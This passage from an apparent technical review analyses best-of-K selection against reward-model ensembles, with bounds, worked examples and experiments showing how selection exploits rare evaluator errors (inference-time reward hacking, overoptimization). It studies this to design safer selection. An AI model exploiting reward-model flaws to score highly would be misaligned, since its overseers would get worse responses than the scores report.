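If two candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with v = 1, the errors alone decide the winner, so I = log 2 and the bound using I is 1.18. The winner's actual average error is 0.56. If one candidate is three points better, it wins 98% of the time. The errors rarely change the winner, so I is only 0.086, the bound using I is 0.41, and the actual average error is 0.06. The theorem gives 1.18 in both cases because its bound does not depend on how far apart the candidates are.

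### An ensemble that always picks the worst candidate

Afrin and Shihab claim a tight bound only for the largest error, when errors are independent and normal. The following construction, which is not in their paper, shows that overstatement and regret can also come arbitrarily close to their bounds.

Let the candidates' qualities be independent standard normal draws, with no prompt offset. Let every evaluator make the same error,

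e_j = −(1+ε)·q,

where ε is a small positive number. The error averages zero and is normal, so it satisfies the theorem's assumption with v = (1+ε)². The combined score is q − (1+ε)q = −εq, which is highest for the worst response. The ensemble therefore always picks the worst of the K candidates, whose quality averages −M_K, and gives it an average score of ε·M_K. It follows that

overstatement = ε·M_K + M_K = √v · M_K,

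regret = M_K − (−M_K) = 2·M_K = 2√v · M_K / (1+ε).

Since M_K approaches √(2·log K) as K grows, overstatement approaches its bound for any ε, and regret approaches its bound if ε also shrinks to zero. So neither the growth rate nor the constant factor in either bound can be improved under the theorem's assumptions.

With ε = 0.01 and K = 32, overstatement averages 2.09 against a bound of 2.66, and regret averages 4.14 against a bound of 5.32. Picking a candidate at random would give a regret of only 2.07, so selection doubles the regret, and a larger K would make the chosen response even worse. The evaluators still agree perfectly with each other. The theorem applies to this ensemble as well as to good ones, so a bound on regret limits the loss but does not guarantee that selection does better than a random pick.

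The bound shows that selection beats a random pick only if it is lower than the regret of a random pick. With 32 candidates and normally distributed quality with variance 1, this requires v below about 0.15. Seven independent evaluators with error variance 1 would be enough, but four would not, because they have v = 0.25. In the normal model, however, those four would choose responses with an average quality of 1.85.

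The construction needs errors that vary slightly more than quality does. If quality and error are jointly normal and the error has the smaller variance, score and quality must be positively correlated, so the winner is better on average than a random pick. This conclusion relies on joint normality, which the theorem does not assume.

### What has to be true

The system must fix its rule for combining scores before it sees the candidates' scores. If it instead returns whichever of 32 responses received the highest score from any one of four evaluators, it is searching over 128 errors, none of which has been reduced by averaging. When each evaluator's error has a variance proxy of 1, the limit on expected overstatement is √(2·log 128) = 3.12. The limit is 2.08 for the mean of the four evaluators if their errors are also normal with a correlation of 0.5.

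The value of v must also hold for the candidates the system draws. An estimate from one model's responses is weak evidence about v for another model, or for the same model with a different prompt or sampling temperature, because the new responses may have features that the evaluators judge less accurately. The theorem extends to searches that use earlier scores to propose new candidates, but only if the assumption holds at every step given all earlier candidates and scores.

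The theorem concerns a single prompt, so v may differ between prompts. To bound the average loss over many prompts, it is enough to know the average of v, because the square root of an average is at least the average of the square roots. The average is not enough for the high-probability bounds on a particular prompt, since v may be much larger than average there.

The scores must also be calibrated to the same scale as target quality. Afrin and Shihab warn that converting each evaluator's scores to ranks does not justify adding them, and suggest fitting the conversion to a common target instead. Even then, a smaller bound can reflect a better choice of scale rather than better selection, because rescaling the scores can change the bound without changing regret. In the example with v = 1, halving every score leaves regret at 0.61 but changes the error to (e − q)/2, which has variance 0.5,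 so the regret bound drops from 5.27 to 3.72.

The tail condition is the hardest to check because measuring the covariance does not establish it. A variance proxy is never smaller than the variance, as *Optimal sub-Gaussian variance proxy for 3-mass distributions* (2025) notes, and it can be much larger. Suppose the evaluators are accurate except that they give an undeserved extra point to the 1% of responses containing a certain phrase. After subtracting its average, the error has variance 0.0099. *On the sub-Gaussianity of the Beta and Dirichlet distributions* (2017) gives the exact variance proxy for a yes-or-no variable, which here is 0.107, nearly eleven times the variance.

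With 64 equally good candidates, there is a 47% chance that at least one contains the phrase, in which case a candidate with the phrase wins. Overstatement averages 0.46, apart from the prompt offset. The theorem gives a valid bound of 0.94 with the correct proxy, but using the variance instead would give 0.29, which is too low. A small sample of scored responses might not contain the phrase, and then even the variance would appear to be zero.

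If only the variances of the errors are known, the guarantee is far weaker. *Maximizing the expected range from dependent observations under mean-variance information* (2014) derives the best possible upper bound on the average gap between the largest and smallest of several variables. For K errors with mean 0 and variance v, the bound is √(2Kv). With v = 1, this is 8 for K = 32 and 45 for K = 1,024, compared with 5.27 and 7.4 from the theorem. The logarithm in the theorem comes entirely from the assumption about tails. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that with heavier tails the largest error can grow as a higher power of log K.

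One way to guarantee the tail condition is to use scores with a limited range. Hoeffding's lemma gives a variance proxy of w²/4 for any mean-zero error confined to an interval of width w. If score and quality both lie between 0 and 1, their difference lies between −1 and 1, so the proxy is 1 and the overstatement bound for 32 candidates is 2.63. Overstatement cannot exceed 1 on this scale, so the bound is valid but uninformative. A useful bound requires evidence that large errors are rare, as well as a limit on their size.

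### Choosing weights to reduce the bound

The theorem also covers weighted averages, as long as the weights are fixed in advance and add up to 1. For a vector of weights u, the variance proxy becomes uᵀΓu, and Afrin and Shihab give the weights that minimize it:

u = Γ⁻¹1 / (1ᵀΓ⁻¹1),

where 1 is the all-ones vector. With these weights, every evaluator's error has the same covariance with the combined error, so no small shift of weight from one evaluator to another can lower the variance further. For independent evaluators the weights are inversely proportional to the error variances. If all evaluators have equal variances and equal correlations, the best weights are equal and the plain mean is already optimal.

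When errors are strongly correlated, the formula can produce negative weights. Suppose two evaluators have error variances of 1 and 4 and a correlation of 0.75. The plain mean has an error variance of 2, which is worse than the better evaluator alone. The optimal weights, 1.25 and −0.25, reduce the variance to 0.875. The second evaluator's score reflects the error that both share, so subtracting a quarter of it cancels part of that error.

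This is risky if the correlation is misjudged. If it is really 0.25, the same weights give a variance of 1.5. A negative weight also rewards responses for scoring badly with that evaluator, which a search can exploit. Developers can instead require nonnegative weights and find the best ones numerically. In this example, that puts all the weight on the first evaluator.

Weighting, like plain averaging, cannot reduce a common-mode error. If that error is independent of the evaluators' separate errors, it adds the same amount to the variance of every weighted average, so it does not affect which weights are best.

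Weights that minimize v also may not minimize regret. Take one evaluator whose error is independent of quality and has variance 4, and another that scores every response zero. The second evaluator's error is −q, with variance 1, and the two errors are uncorrelated. The formula puts a weight of 0.8 on the useless evaluator and 0.2 on the other, which lowers v from 4 to 0.8 and the regret bound for 32 candidates from 10.5 to 4.7. But the combined score is the first evaluator's score divided by five, so it selects the same responses as the first evaluator alone, and regret stays at 1.14. If the second evaluator's error were independent of quality instead, the covariance matrix, weights and bound would be the same, but regret would be 0.53.

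Evidence from language-model judges is mixed. In *JudgeMoE* (2026), the strongest fixed combination used weights based on the covariance of the judges' errors on labeled validation data. Kohli tried weights based on the inverse of the matrix of error correlations, along with two other established methods. On three datasets, the best single judge was more accurate than every combination.

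## When more candidates make the chosen response worse

The logarithmic bounds depend on very large errors being very rare. Developers usually have evidence only that the scores are close to the truth on average for typical responses. But best-of-K selection favors atypical responses, so even when an evaluator's average error is small, a large error on a rare response can determine which response is chosen once K is large.

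Suppose that one response in 100 has a flaw that leads every evaluator to give it a score of 1, although its quality is 0. The quality of the other responses is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the evaluators score them exactly. A flawed response wins whenever one is among the candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^K. Otherwise the system picks the best of K sound responses, which has expected quality K/(K+1). The winner's expected quality is therefore 0.99^K · K/(K+1).

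| K | Chance that a flawed response wins | Average winning score | Average quality of winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 32 | 27.5% | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 500 | 99.3% | 1.00 | 0.01 |

The chosen response's average quality peaks at 9 or 10 candidates. With 69 or more, the chosen response is worse on average than a single response drawn without selection, even though the winning score keeps rising. The evaluators never disagree, and adding more evaluators with the same flaw would change nothing. Their mean squared error on ordinary responses is 0.01, and a random test set of 100 responses has a 37% chance of containing no flawed response.

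### What a small average error can guarantee

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) work out what follows from assuming only that the average error is small. They define ε² as the mean squared difference between score and quality over the model's ordinary responses to a prompt. Both score and quality lie between 0 and some maximum R.

Their regret is the expected quality of a comparison policy's responses minus that of the system's output. A comparison policy is any rule for producing responses, such as "return a random response from the best 5% of what the model writes". Unlike the shortfall relative to the best of the K candidates, this regret also counts quality lost when none of the candidates is good.

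The guarantees depend on how often the model produces the comparison policy's responses. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes response y, and π*(y) the probability under the comparison policy. The coverage coefficient C is the average of π*(y)/π(y) over responses from the comparison policy. For the policy that draws from the best 5%, every ratio is 20, so C = 20. A larger C means the model writes such responses less often.

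Since ε² is an average over everything the model writes, the evaluator could make all its mistakes within that best 5%. The mean squared error there could then be as high as 20ε², or Cε² in general. An algorithm that sees only scores cannot tell whether this is so. Huang and colleagues prove that for any algorithm, however much computing it uses, there are cases in which regret is at least

¼ · √(C·ε²),

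provided C is at least 16. With C = 20 and ε² = 0.01, this is 0.11.

For best-of-K selection they prove an upper bound with two opposing terms. Leaving out constant factors, it is

R·C·log(R/ε)/K + √(K·ε²),

for K above a constant multiple of C·log(R/ε). The first term falls with K because more candidates make it likelier that at least one is as good as the comparison policy's responses. The second term rises because more candidates also make it likelier that one has a large error. It grows as √K, like the bound on the range of K errors when only their variance is known.

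The best K balances the two terms and gives a regret of order ε^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. The limit for all algorithms is proportional to ε. Reducing ε 1,000-fold would therefore lower that limit 1,000-fold, but the best-of-K bound only about 100-fold. Huang and colleagues show that a sharper proof could not close this gap, because for every K there are cases with a regret of order ε^(2/3).

Best-of-K does better if π*(y)/π(y) never exceeds some moderate number C_∞. The first term then becomes R·exp(−K/C_∞). For example, suppose C_∞ = 20, R = 1 and ε² = 0.0001. Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.41 at K = 20, falls to its minimum of 0.11 near K = 91, and rises to 0.32 at K = 1,000. At K = 10,000 it is 1, which is uninformative because regret can't exceed 1. The turning point depends on the coverage and the error for each prompt, and developers usually know neither.

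### Limiting how much likelier a response can become

Best-of-K selection can make a response up to K times as likely as it was under the model. Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, whose limit does not grow with K. It gives a response with score s the weight

w = max(0, (s − c)/β),

and aims to return each response with probability w times its ordinary probability. The developer sets β, and the algorithm finds the cutoff c:

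1. Draw K responses, score them, and choose c so that their weights average 1.
2. Go through a new set of K responses in turn, accepting each with probability w/M, where M = (R − c)/β is the largest possible weight.
3. Return the first accepted response. If there is none, draw one more and return it without selection.

The algorithm approximately maximizes the expected score minus a penalty of β times the χ² divergence from the model's ordinary distribution. The χ² divergence is (C − 1)/2, where C is the coverage coefficient of the new distribution. A smaller β makes the algorithm favor high scores more strongly.

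In the rare-flaw example with β = 0.03, the cutoff is about 0.76 and the largest weight is about 7.9. Flawed responses then make up 7.9% of outputs, no matter how many candidates the system draws. Quality averages 0.85, compared with 0.82 for best-of-K at the best K.

The regret of InferenceTimePessimism is at most a constant times √(C·ε²) + β·C + ε²/β, once K is large enough for the chosen β. With β = √(ε²/C), this bound matches the lower bound for all algorithms up to a constant, but choosing that β again requires knowing C and ε. Quality can still fall as K grows, but not below the guaranteed level.

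Huang and colleagues tested the algorithm on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, with four small language models and four reward models. They generated about 20,000 responses per problem and compared ordinary best-of-K at K = 8,192 with InferenceTimePessimism at its best β. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to unselected responses for the weakest reward model, OASST, and the largest, ArmoRM.

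| Generating model | OASST, best-of-K | OASST, pessimism | ArmoRM, best-of-K | ArmoRM, pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6 | +0.9 | +13.1 | +12.4 |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1 | +0.3 | +5.9 | +4.8 |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1 | +4.2 | +63.7 | +53.2 |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4 | +5.2 | +30.5 | +29.7 |

With OASST, selecting from 8,192 candidates was worse than not selecting at all, and pessimism prevented the loss. With ArmoRM, pessimism reduced the gain from selection, by a sixth for Mistral-7B. The comparison gave pessimism an advantage because the experimenters tuned β but not K. When they tuned both, the two methods performed about equally. Their theory predicts this for answers that are simply right or wrong. If the comparison policy picks a correct answer at random, C and C_∞ are equal, and well-tuned best-of-K is already close to optimal.

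### Finding the turning point

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the hacking threshold as the point at which overoptimization begins. They replace each score with its percentile u among the model's responses. Let g(u) be the average quality of responses at percentile u. Since the winner's percentile has density K·u^(K−1), its expected quality is

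f(K) = ∫ g(u) · K·u^(K−1) du.

The integral runs from 0 to 1. In the rare-flaw example, g rises steadily up to the 99th percentile and then drops to zero, which puts the threshold between 9 and 10.

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that, for any bounded function g, f either is monotonic or has exactly one turning point. They also give conditions for each case. For example, overoptimization occurs if g rises at the lowest percentiles and falls at the highest.

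The theorem is too broad. Take g(u) = u − u¹⁰ + u¹⁰⁰, for which

f(K) = K/(K+1) − K/(K+10) + K/(K+100).

Expected quality rises to 0.55 at K = 4, falls to 0.45 at K = 26, and then climbs toward 1. By the paper's conditions it should rise throughout, because g rises at both ends. The theorem holds if g has a single peak, as in the rare-flaw example. For other shapes, a developer who finds one turning point cannot assume it is the only one. Whether expected quality rises or falls at very large K depends on the slope of g at the top percentiles, where data are scarcest.

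Their method for choosing K, HedgeTune, looks for the value at which the slope of f is zero:

∫ g(u) · (1 + K·log u) · u^(K−1) du = 0.

It estimates g from a sample of responses with both a score and a quality label, so it needs a quality anchor. The same approach can tune soft best-of-K, which picks a candidate at random with probability proportional to exp(γ·score). At γ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and as γ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-K.

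Khalaf and colleagues tested this on 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt. The scores equaled true reward except among the top-scoring responses, where a higher score meant a lower true reward. When this reversal affected only the top 5%, and there were roughly 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-K with a tuned γ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-K. They also tested small trained reward models, some of which ranked responses so badly that the best setting was γ = 0, which means no selection.

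### Heavy-tailed errors and dependent errors

Whether quality eventually falls depends on how fast large errors become rare and on whether errors are related to quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a score as the sum of quality and an error. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t. When the error is heavy-tailed, an extremely high score usually comes from an extreme error.

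Best-of-K with a large K resembles keeping only responses that score above a threshold t. Suppose the error in the score is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail. Then, under mild further conditions, the average quality of the kept responses returns to the model's ordinary average as t grows, so extreme selection achieves nothing. If the error instead has a light enough tail, as normal errors do, and quality has no upper limit, average quality grows without limit.

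Gui and colleagues simulated bounded quality with up to 512 candidates and errors drawn from Student's t distribution, whose tail gets heavier as its degrees of freedom decrease. With 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, quality fell at every correlation they tried. With 30, it rose throughout, although under their theory it must eventually fall. Finding no decline up to K = 512 therefore does not rule one out at larger K.

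Heavy tails are an even greater problem for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, the main concern of Kwa and colleagues. They prove that, with heavy tails, a policy can reach any average score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model in KL divergence. The policy does this by producing responses that score above t with probability about c/t, which adds at least c to the average score as t grows. Best-of-K cannot do this because it never makes a response more than K times as likely as it is under the original model.

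Light tails do not guarantee improvement if errors depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of quality, with variance 4 when quality is between −1 and 1 and zero variance otherwise. Very high scores then come almost entirely from responses in that middle range. The paper says average quality approaches 0 as the score rises, but the correct limit is 1, because better responses within the range need a smaller error to reach a high score. Either way, average quality levels off.

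*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes a simple case in which normal errors do make quality fall. Correct answers have normally distributed scores with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w. If μ_c > μ_w, going from one candidate to two improves accuracy. But if σ_w > σ_c, the highest-scoring wrong answer eventually overtakes the highest-scoring correct one, at roughly

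K = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

This is an approximate crossing point, not the exact best K. It is extremely sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. With means one point apart, the crossing point is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, about 260 if they differ by 0.3, and about 270,000 if they differ by 0.2.

Kwa and colleagues' main measurements of tails are now of historical interest. They scored 16,000 responses from Llama 2 7B-chat with the reward model Starling 7B-alpha and found a roughly normal distribution. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores but found only modest scores. Starling's results on random text were ambiguous. All of these measurements are of scores, and errors could be distributed differently. Gao and colleagues had seen true reward fall with small reward models, so Kwa and colleagues suspected that errors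 depend on quality, for instance because responses with very large errors tend to have features that people dislike.

### Softer selection, frequent answers and familiar responses

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, derive regret bounds for soft best-of-K. They convert both score and quality to percentiles and measure error by

ε_γ = (1/γ) · log E[exp(γ·(quality − score)²)],

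averaged over the model's ordinary responses. As γ approaches zero this becomes the mean squared error, and as γ grows it approaches the largest squared error on any response. In the rare-flaw example with the original scores, it is 0.017 at γ = 1, 0.18 at γ = 5 and 1 in the limit. A greedier rule is therefore more exposed to the worst errors.

For ordinary best-of-K, their bound on regret relative to the best possible response is

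√ε_∞ · (√C_s + √C_q) + √(2·log(1 + (C_s − 1)/K)).

Here C_s is one divided by the probability that the model writes a response with the highest possible score, and C_q is the same for the highest quality. This bound shrinks as K grows, while the bound of Huang and colleagues rises. The two are compatible because the first term here uses the largest error, which can make the bound too loose to be informative. In the rare-flaw example, C_s is 100 and the largest error is about 1, so the first term is at least about 10. Regret cannot exceed 1, so the bound can keep shrinking above that limit while quality collapses.

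The bound for soft best-of-K replaces ε_∞ with the smaller ε_γ but adds a term log(C_q)/γ, so a moderate γ can be best. In the rare-flaw example with very many candidates, γ = 11 gives an average quality of 0.82, which matches ordinary best-of-K at its best K. Aminian and colleagues tested soft best-of-K on adversarial safety questions with up to 256 candidates and measured quality with a language-model judge. With a weak reward model, the quality of responses chosen by ordinary best-of-K declined at large K, and soft selection reduced the decline.

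*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) also uses how often each answer appears. It discards every answer that makes up less than a fraction α of the K samples and picks the highest-scoring answer from the rest. If the average squared error is at most ε², then any answer the model gives with probability at least α has a squared error of at most ε²/α, because a larger error would by itself push the average above ε². The filter removes rarer answers, which can have larger errors while the average stays within ε².

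They allow the system to submit m answers and score only the best one. Let C be one divided by the probability that the model gives the best answer. With a suitable α and a K somewhat larger than C, regret is at most the error on the best answer plus a constant times √(C·ε²/m). They prove that no method can improve on this worst-case bound by more than a constant factor. They also construct cases in which the regret of ordinary best-of-K grows as √(K·ε²/m) until it reaches a constant. Majority voting can fail even with a perfect reward model, because the most common answer may be wrong.

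Di and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024 competition problems, varying K from 100 to 2,000. Best-of-K tended to get worse as K grew. Best-of-Majority stayed roughly level and beat both best-of-K and majority voting from 200 samples on. Best-of-Majority works on math problems because many different solutions end in the same answer. For essays, where no two responses are alike, it would need another way to group them. It also discards correct answers that the model rarely produces.

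*From Curiosity to Caution* instead lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. Its predictions should be worse on responses unlike those it trained on, so the method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from the score. Penalizing disagreement between evaluators is also a form of pessimism, but it would miss the flaw in the example because all the evaluators agree on it.

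The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model, with the small network trained only on GSM8K problems. On GSM8K, selection by reward alone peaked at 79.3% accuracy and fell to 71.5% at K = 512. With the penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and ended at 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with reward alone and from 18.5% to 11.0% with reward and penalty combined. Selection by the penalty alone ended at 22.1%. It also did better than the combination on MATH-500, a harder set of math problems.

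On the harder tasks, the reward model made selection worse. Familiarity may also have helped partly by favoring responses in the required format. In one example from the paper, the reward model's top choice out of 1,000 was a long, wrong response that ignored the required answer format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. A correct response in the right format rose from 976th to first. On tasks where correct formatting matters, preferring typical responses improves accuracy even if the penalty does not detect errors in reasoning.

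### Why a √log K bound and a √K bound can both be true

The results differ in what they assume about error and in what they bound.

| Result | Condition on error | What it bounds or predicts | As K grows | Effect of an ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afrin and Shihab | Sub-Gaussian with variance proxy v | Regret relative to the best candidate | Bound grows as √log K | Lowers v, but not its shared part |
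| Huang and colleagues, best-of-K | Mean squared error ε² | Regret relative to a comparison policy | Bound falls, then grows as √K | Lowers ε², but not its shared part |
| Huang and colleagues, pessimism | Mean squared error ε² | Regret relative to a comparison policy | Bound levels off | Same |
| Di and colleagues | ε² and the error on the best answer | Regret relative to the best answer | Bound levels off | Lowers both, but not their shared parts |
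| Aminian and colleagues, best-of-K | Largest error on any response | Regret relative to the best possible response | Bound falls to a floor | Helps only if evaluators err on different responses |
| Kwa and colleagues | Heavy-tailed, independent of quality | Average quality at extreme scores | Quality returns to the ordinary average | Errors stay heavy-tailed |
| Khalaf and colleagues | Known quality at each score percentile | Expected quality for each K | Depends on the top percentiles | Changes the curve, so K needs new tuning |

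Averaging equally accurate evaluators divides ε² by the effective panel size, so K can be larger by the same factor before √(K·ε²) reaches a given level. Four evaluators with an error correlation of 0.5 allow only 1.6 times as many candidates. (Prompt offsets should be subtracted first, since they add to ε² without affecting the choice.)

Afrin and Shihab's bound fixes v, which limits the probability of large errors of every size. Huang and colleagues' bound fixes only the mean squared error, ε², so errors can be larger if they are rarer. A flaw that occurs with probability p and adds δ to the score contributes p·δ² to ε². Among K candidates, the most damaging flaws have a probability of about 1/K, because they are then common enough to appear and otherwise as large as ε² allows. Setting p = 1/K and p·δ² = ε² gives δ = √(K·ε²).

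With ε² = 0.0001, the worst flaw changes with K as follows:

| K | Probability of flaw | Error δ = √(K·ε²) | Variance proxy v | √(2v·log K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.0011 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.32 | 0.0072 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.054 | 1.00 |

The last column is the sub-Gaussian bound on expected overstatement, excluding the prompt offset, and it agrees with √(K·ε²) in every row. The bound grows as √K because the table uses a different evaluator for each K, with the same ε² but a larger v. For any one of these evaluators, v is fixed and the bound grows only as √log K. The flaw in the first row cannot cause a loss of more than 0.10, however large K becomes.

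Applying the √log K bound at K = 10,000 requires evidence about flaws that occur once in 10,000 responses. Measuring the average error on a few hundred responses cannot provide that evidence.

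## Experiments with a known reference reward

To see how rare flaws affect selection, an experimenter needs to know the quality of thousands of responses to each prompt, far more than people can grade. In 2022, Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by using a large reward model in place of human preferences. This gold reward model defines quality for the experiment, so its scores are correct by definition, and producing them takes only computing time. Many later tests of ensembles use the same design.

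### How the design works

The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early project to train language models on human feedback. The experiment had four steps:

1. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts.
2. The gold model scored both responses, and the higher-scoring one received the label "preferred". This produced 100,000 labeled pairs, a tenth of them held out for testing.
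3. Smaller reward models, called proxies, learned from these labels. They had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. A proxy picked the best of K new responses, and the gold model scored its pick.

One pool of N responses per prompt is enough to estimate the best-of-K result for every K up to N. If K responses are drawn at random from the pool, the one with the i-th lowest proxy score wins when the draw includes it and the other K−1 all come from the i−1 responses below it. This happens with probability C(i−1, K−1)/C(N, K), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Averaging the gold scores with these probabilities as weights gives the winner's expected gold score. As K approaches N, a few responses per prompt carry almost all the weight, so the estimates are noisiest at the largest K, where a decline in gold score would appear.

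Gao and colleagues fitted a simple curve to the results. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let R be the gain in gold score over unselected responses. For best-of-K selection,

R(d) = d·(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). They chose this form from data with up to 1,000 candidates and then used it to predict the results with up to 60,000, which it did accurately.

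In the normal model from the worked example, β would be close to zero. The winner's quality is M_K/√(1+v), and M_K is about 1.3 times d for any K from 4 to 60,000, so quality rises almost linearly with d. Gao and colleagues accordingly attributed part of the shortfall in α to ordinary noise and most of β to responses unlike the proxy's training data. β shrank smoothly as proxies got larger.

The curve is quite flat near its peak. If the peak is at 6 nats, or about 1,100 candidates, the formula still gives 92% of the maximum gain at 60,000 candidates. Drawing 55 times too many therefore wastes a lot of computation but loses only 8% of the gain. However, the curve is an average over prompts, so quality could collapse on a few of them without a visible drop in the curve.

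The size of the training set mattered too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A larger generating model gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. These measurements are dated, since all the models were versions of GPT-3.

### What a gold model hides

These experiments define quality as the gold model's score. If the gold model overrates confident answers, proxies trained on its labels learn to overrate them too, and this is counted as success.

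The normal model illustrates how much this can hide. Suppose true quality has variance 1, the gold model adds an error with variance 0.5, and the proxy copies that error and adds an independent one, also with variance 0.5. With 32 candidates, the winner's proxy score averages 2.93, its gold score 2.20 and its true quality 1.46. An experimenter comparing the proxy with the gold model would report an overstatement of 0.73, half the actual 1.46.

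Gao and colleagues called this mismatch between labels and human intent the main limitation of their work. They also warned that their results might not transfer to real preferences because reward models are substantially correlated. The gold model and the proxies were built from similar pretrained models, so they may misjudge unfamiliar responses in the same way. A proxy would then seem safer to search against than it is, so a fall in gold score is stronger evidence of a problem than the absence of a fall is evidence of safety.

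### Five reward models that differ only in seed

In 2023, Coste and colleagues used the design to test ensembles. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters and came from AlpacaFarm, a public collection of instructions and preference data. Each ensemble had five proxies, fine-tuned from the same pretrained model on the same 46,000 pairs. The proxies differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the output layer and the order of the training data. The main experiments used proxies with 44 million parameters. Coste and colleagues trained proxies on labels that all matched the gold model, and also on a version with a random 25% of the labels wrong, to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

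They combined the scores s_1, …, s_J in three ways:

- The mean rule uses the average score, s̄.
- The worst-case rule uses the lowest score, min s_j.
- The variance-penalized rule uses s̄ − λD, where D is the disagreement (the variance of the scores for that response) and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose all five proxies give response A a score of 1. Four of them give response B a score of 0.8, and the fifth gives it 3. The mean rule selects B, whose average is 1.24. The worst-case rule gives B 0.8, and the variance-penalized rule with λ = 0.5 gives it 0.85, so both select A.

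With up to 12,500 candidates per prompt, ensembles reached final gold scores up to about 30% higher than the single-proxy average when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of them were wrong. But with the wrong labels, the mean rule still overoptimized, and its gold score peaked and then declined. Coste and colleagues saw no such decline with the other two rules, using λ = 0.5 where a penalty applied. Going from three to four members helped noticeably, but a fifth usually added little.

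A percentage gain in reward depends on where the scale's zero is set, and the paper's other measure, the win rate, shows a less dramatic effect. With noisy labels and all 12,500 candidates, the mean rule's pick beat a single proxy's pick on 57.8% of prompts, compared with 58.3% for the worst-case rule and 58.2% for the variance-penalized rule. The standard deviation across the single proxies was about one point. The cautious rules therefore prevented a decline in the average score without winning noticeably more often than the mean rule, possibly because they avoided very bad picks on a small number of prompts.

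The proxy with the highest loss on held-out comparisons did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did, so checking each proxy's accuracy beforehand would not have replaced this test.

Even the better picks contained errors that a gold reward model may not detect. When the prompt asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the three rules chose answers that put it 17.6, 10.7 and 23.7 miles away. At most one of these distances can be right, and a reward model cannot look up the correct one.

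### When a worst-case rule helps

If the evaluators' scores are on a common scale, the lowest score has the lowest signed error (score minus reference reward), so the worst-case rule overrates a response only when every evaluator does.

The three rules give no such protection against a common-mode error. Adding c to every member's score raises both the mean and the minimum by c and leaves D unchanged, so all three rules raise the response's combined score by c, whatever the value of λ. The median also rises by c.

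When ensemble members do not share errors, the best rule for combining their scores depends on how the errors are distributed. If five members have independent normal errors with variance σ², the error variance is 0.2σ² for their mean and about 0.45σ² for their minimum, so taking the minimum mostly adds noise. The minimum is also too low on average, but by the same amount for every response, so this does not affect selection.

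Taking the minimum score works better than taking the mean when ensemble members make rare, large overestimates. Suppose each of five members independently gives 1% of responses five points too many. Among 12,500 candidates, the mean is then at least one point too high for about 610 and at least two points too high for about 12. The minimum is too high only if all five members overestimate the same response, which happens once in 10 billion responses. However, a single member's underestimate can eliminate a good response when the minimum is used. With thousands of candidates this often matters little, because other good ones remain.

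The worst-case rule also needs the members' scores to be on comparable scales. If one member's offset for a prompt is three points lower than the others', the lowest score will usually be that member's, so the ensemble will usually act as a single evaluator. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, kept the offsets close together by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair.

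### Separately pretrained models and human labels

Gleave and Irving had suggested training several language models from scratch so that the members of an ensemble would differ more. Eisenstein and colleagues did this with T5, a family of language models from Google. At each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, they pretrained five models with different seeds, which determined the starting weights and the sample of training text. For each task, they then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per size. Two tasks used human preferences, one for summaries of Reddit posts and one for helpful replies in a dialogue. A third used labels for whether one text supports another, to reward factually consistent news summaries.

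On held-out human preferences, the 25 models of a given size had nearly the same accuracy, with a standard deviation below one point. But they often disagreed about which candidate was best. With 64 candidate summaries, two of the largest reward models picked the same one 43% of the time if they started from the same pretrained model and 26% if they did not.

Their scores for the winning summaries also differed. The largest models gave their own winners an average score of 2.88. Other models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model gave those summaries 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Evaluators with the same pretraining therefore revealed less than half as much inflation as evaluators with different pretraining (0.25 versus 0.53). Even the 0.53 probably understates the inflation, because all the models were trained on the same preference data.

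To test selection, Eisenstein and colleagues compared the chosen responses with unselected ones, using a larger T5 reward model as the reference. For the largest evaluators, the chosen response won this often:

| Evaluator | Summaries, K = 64 | Dialogue, K = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
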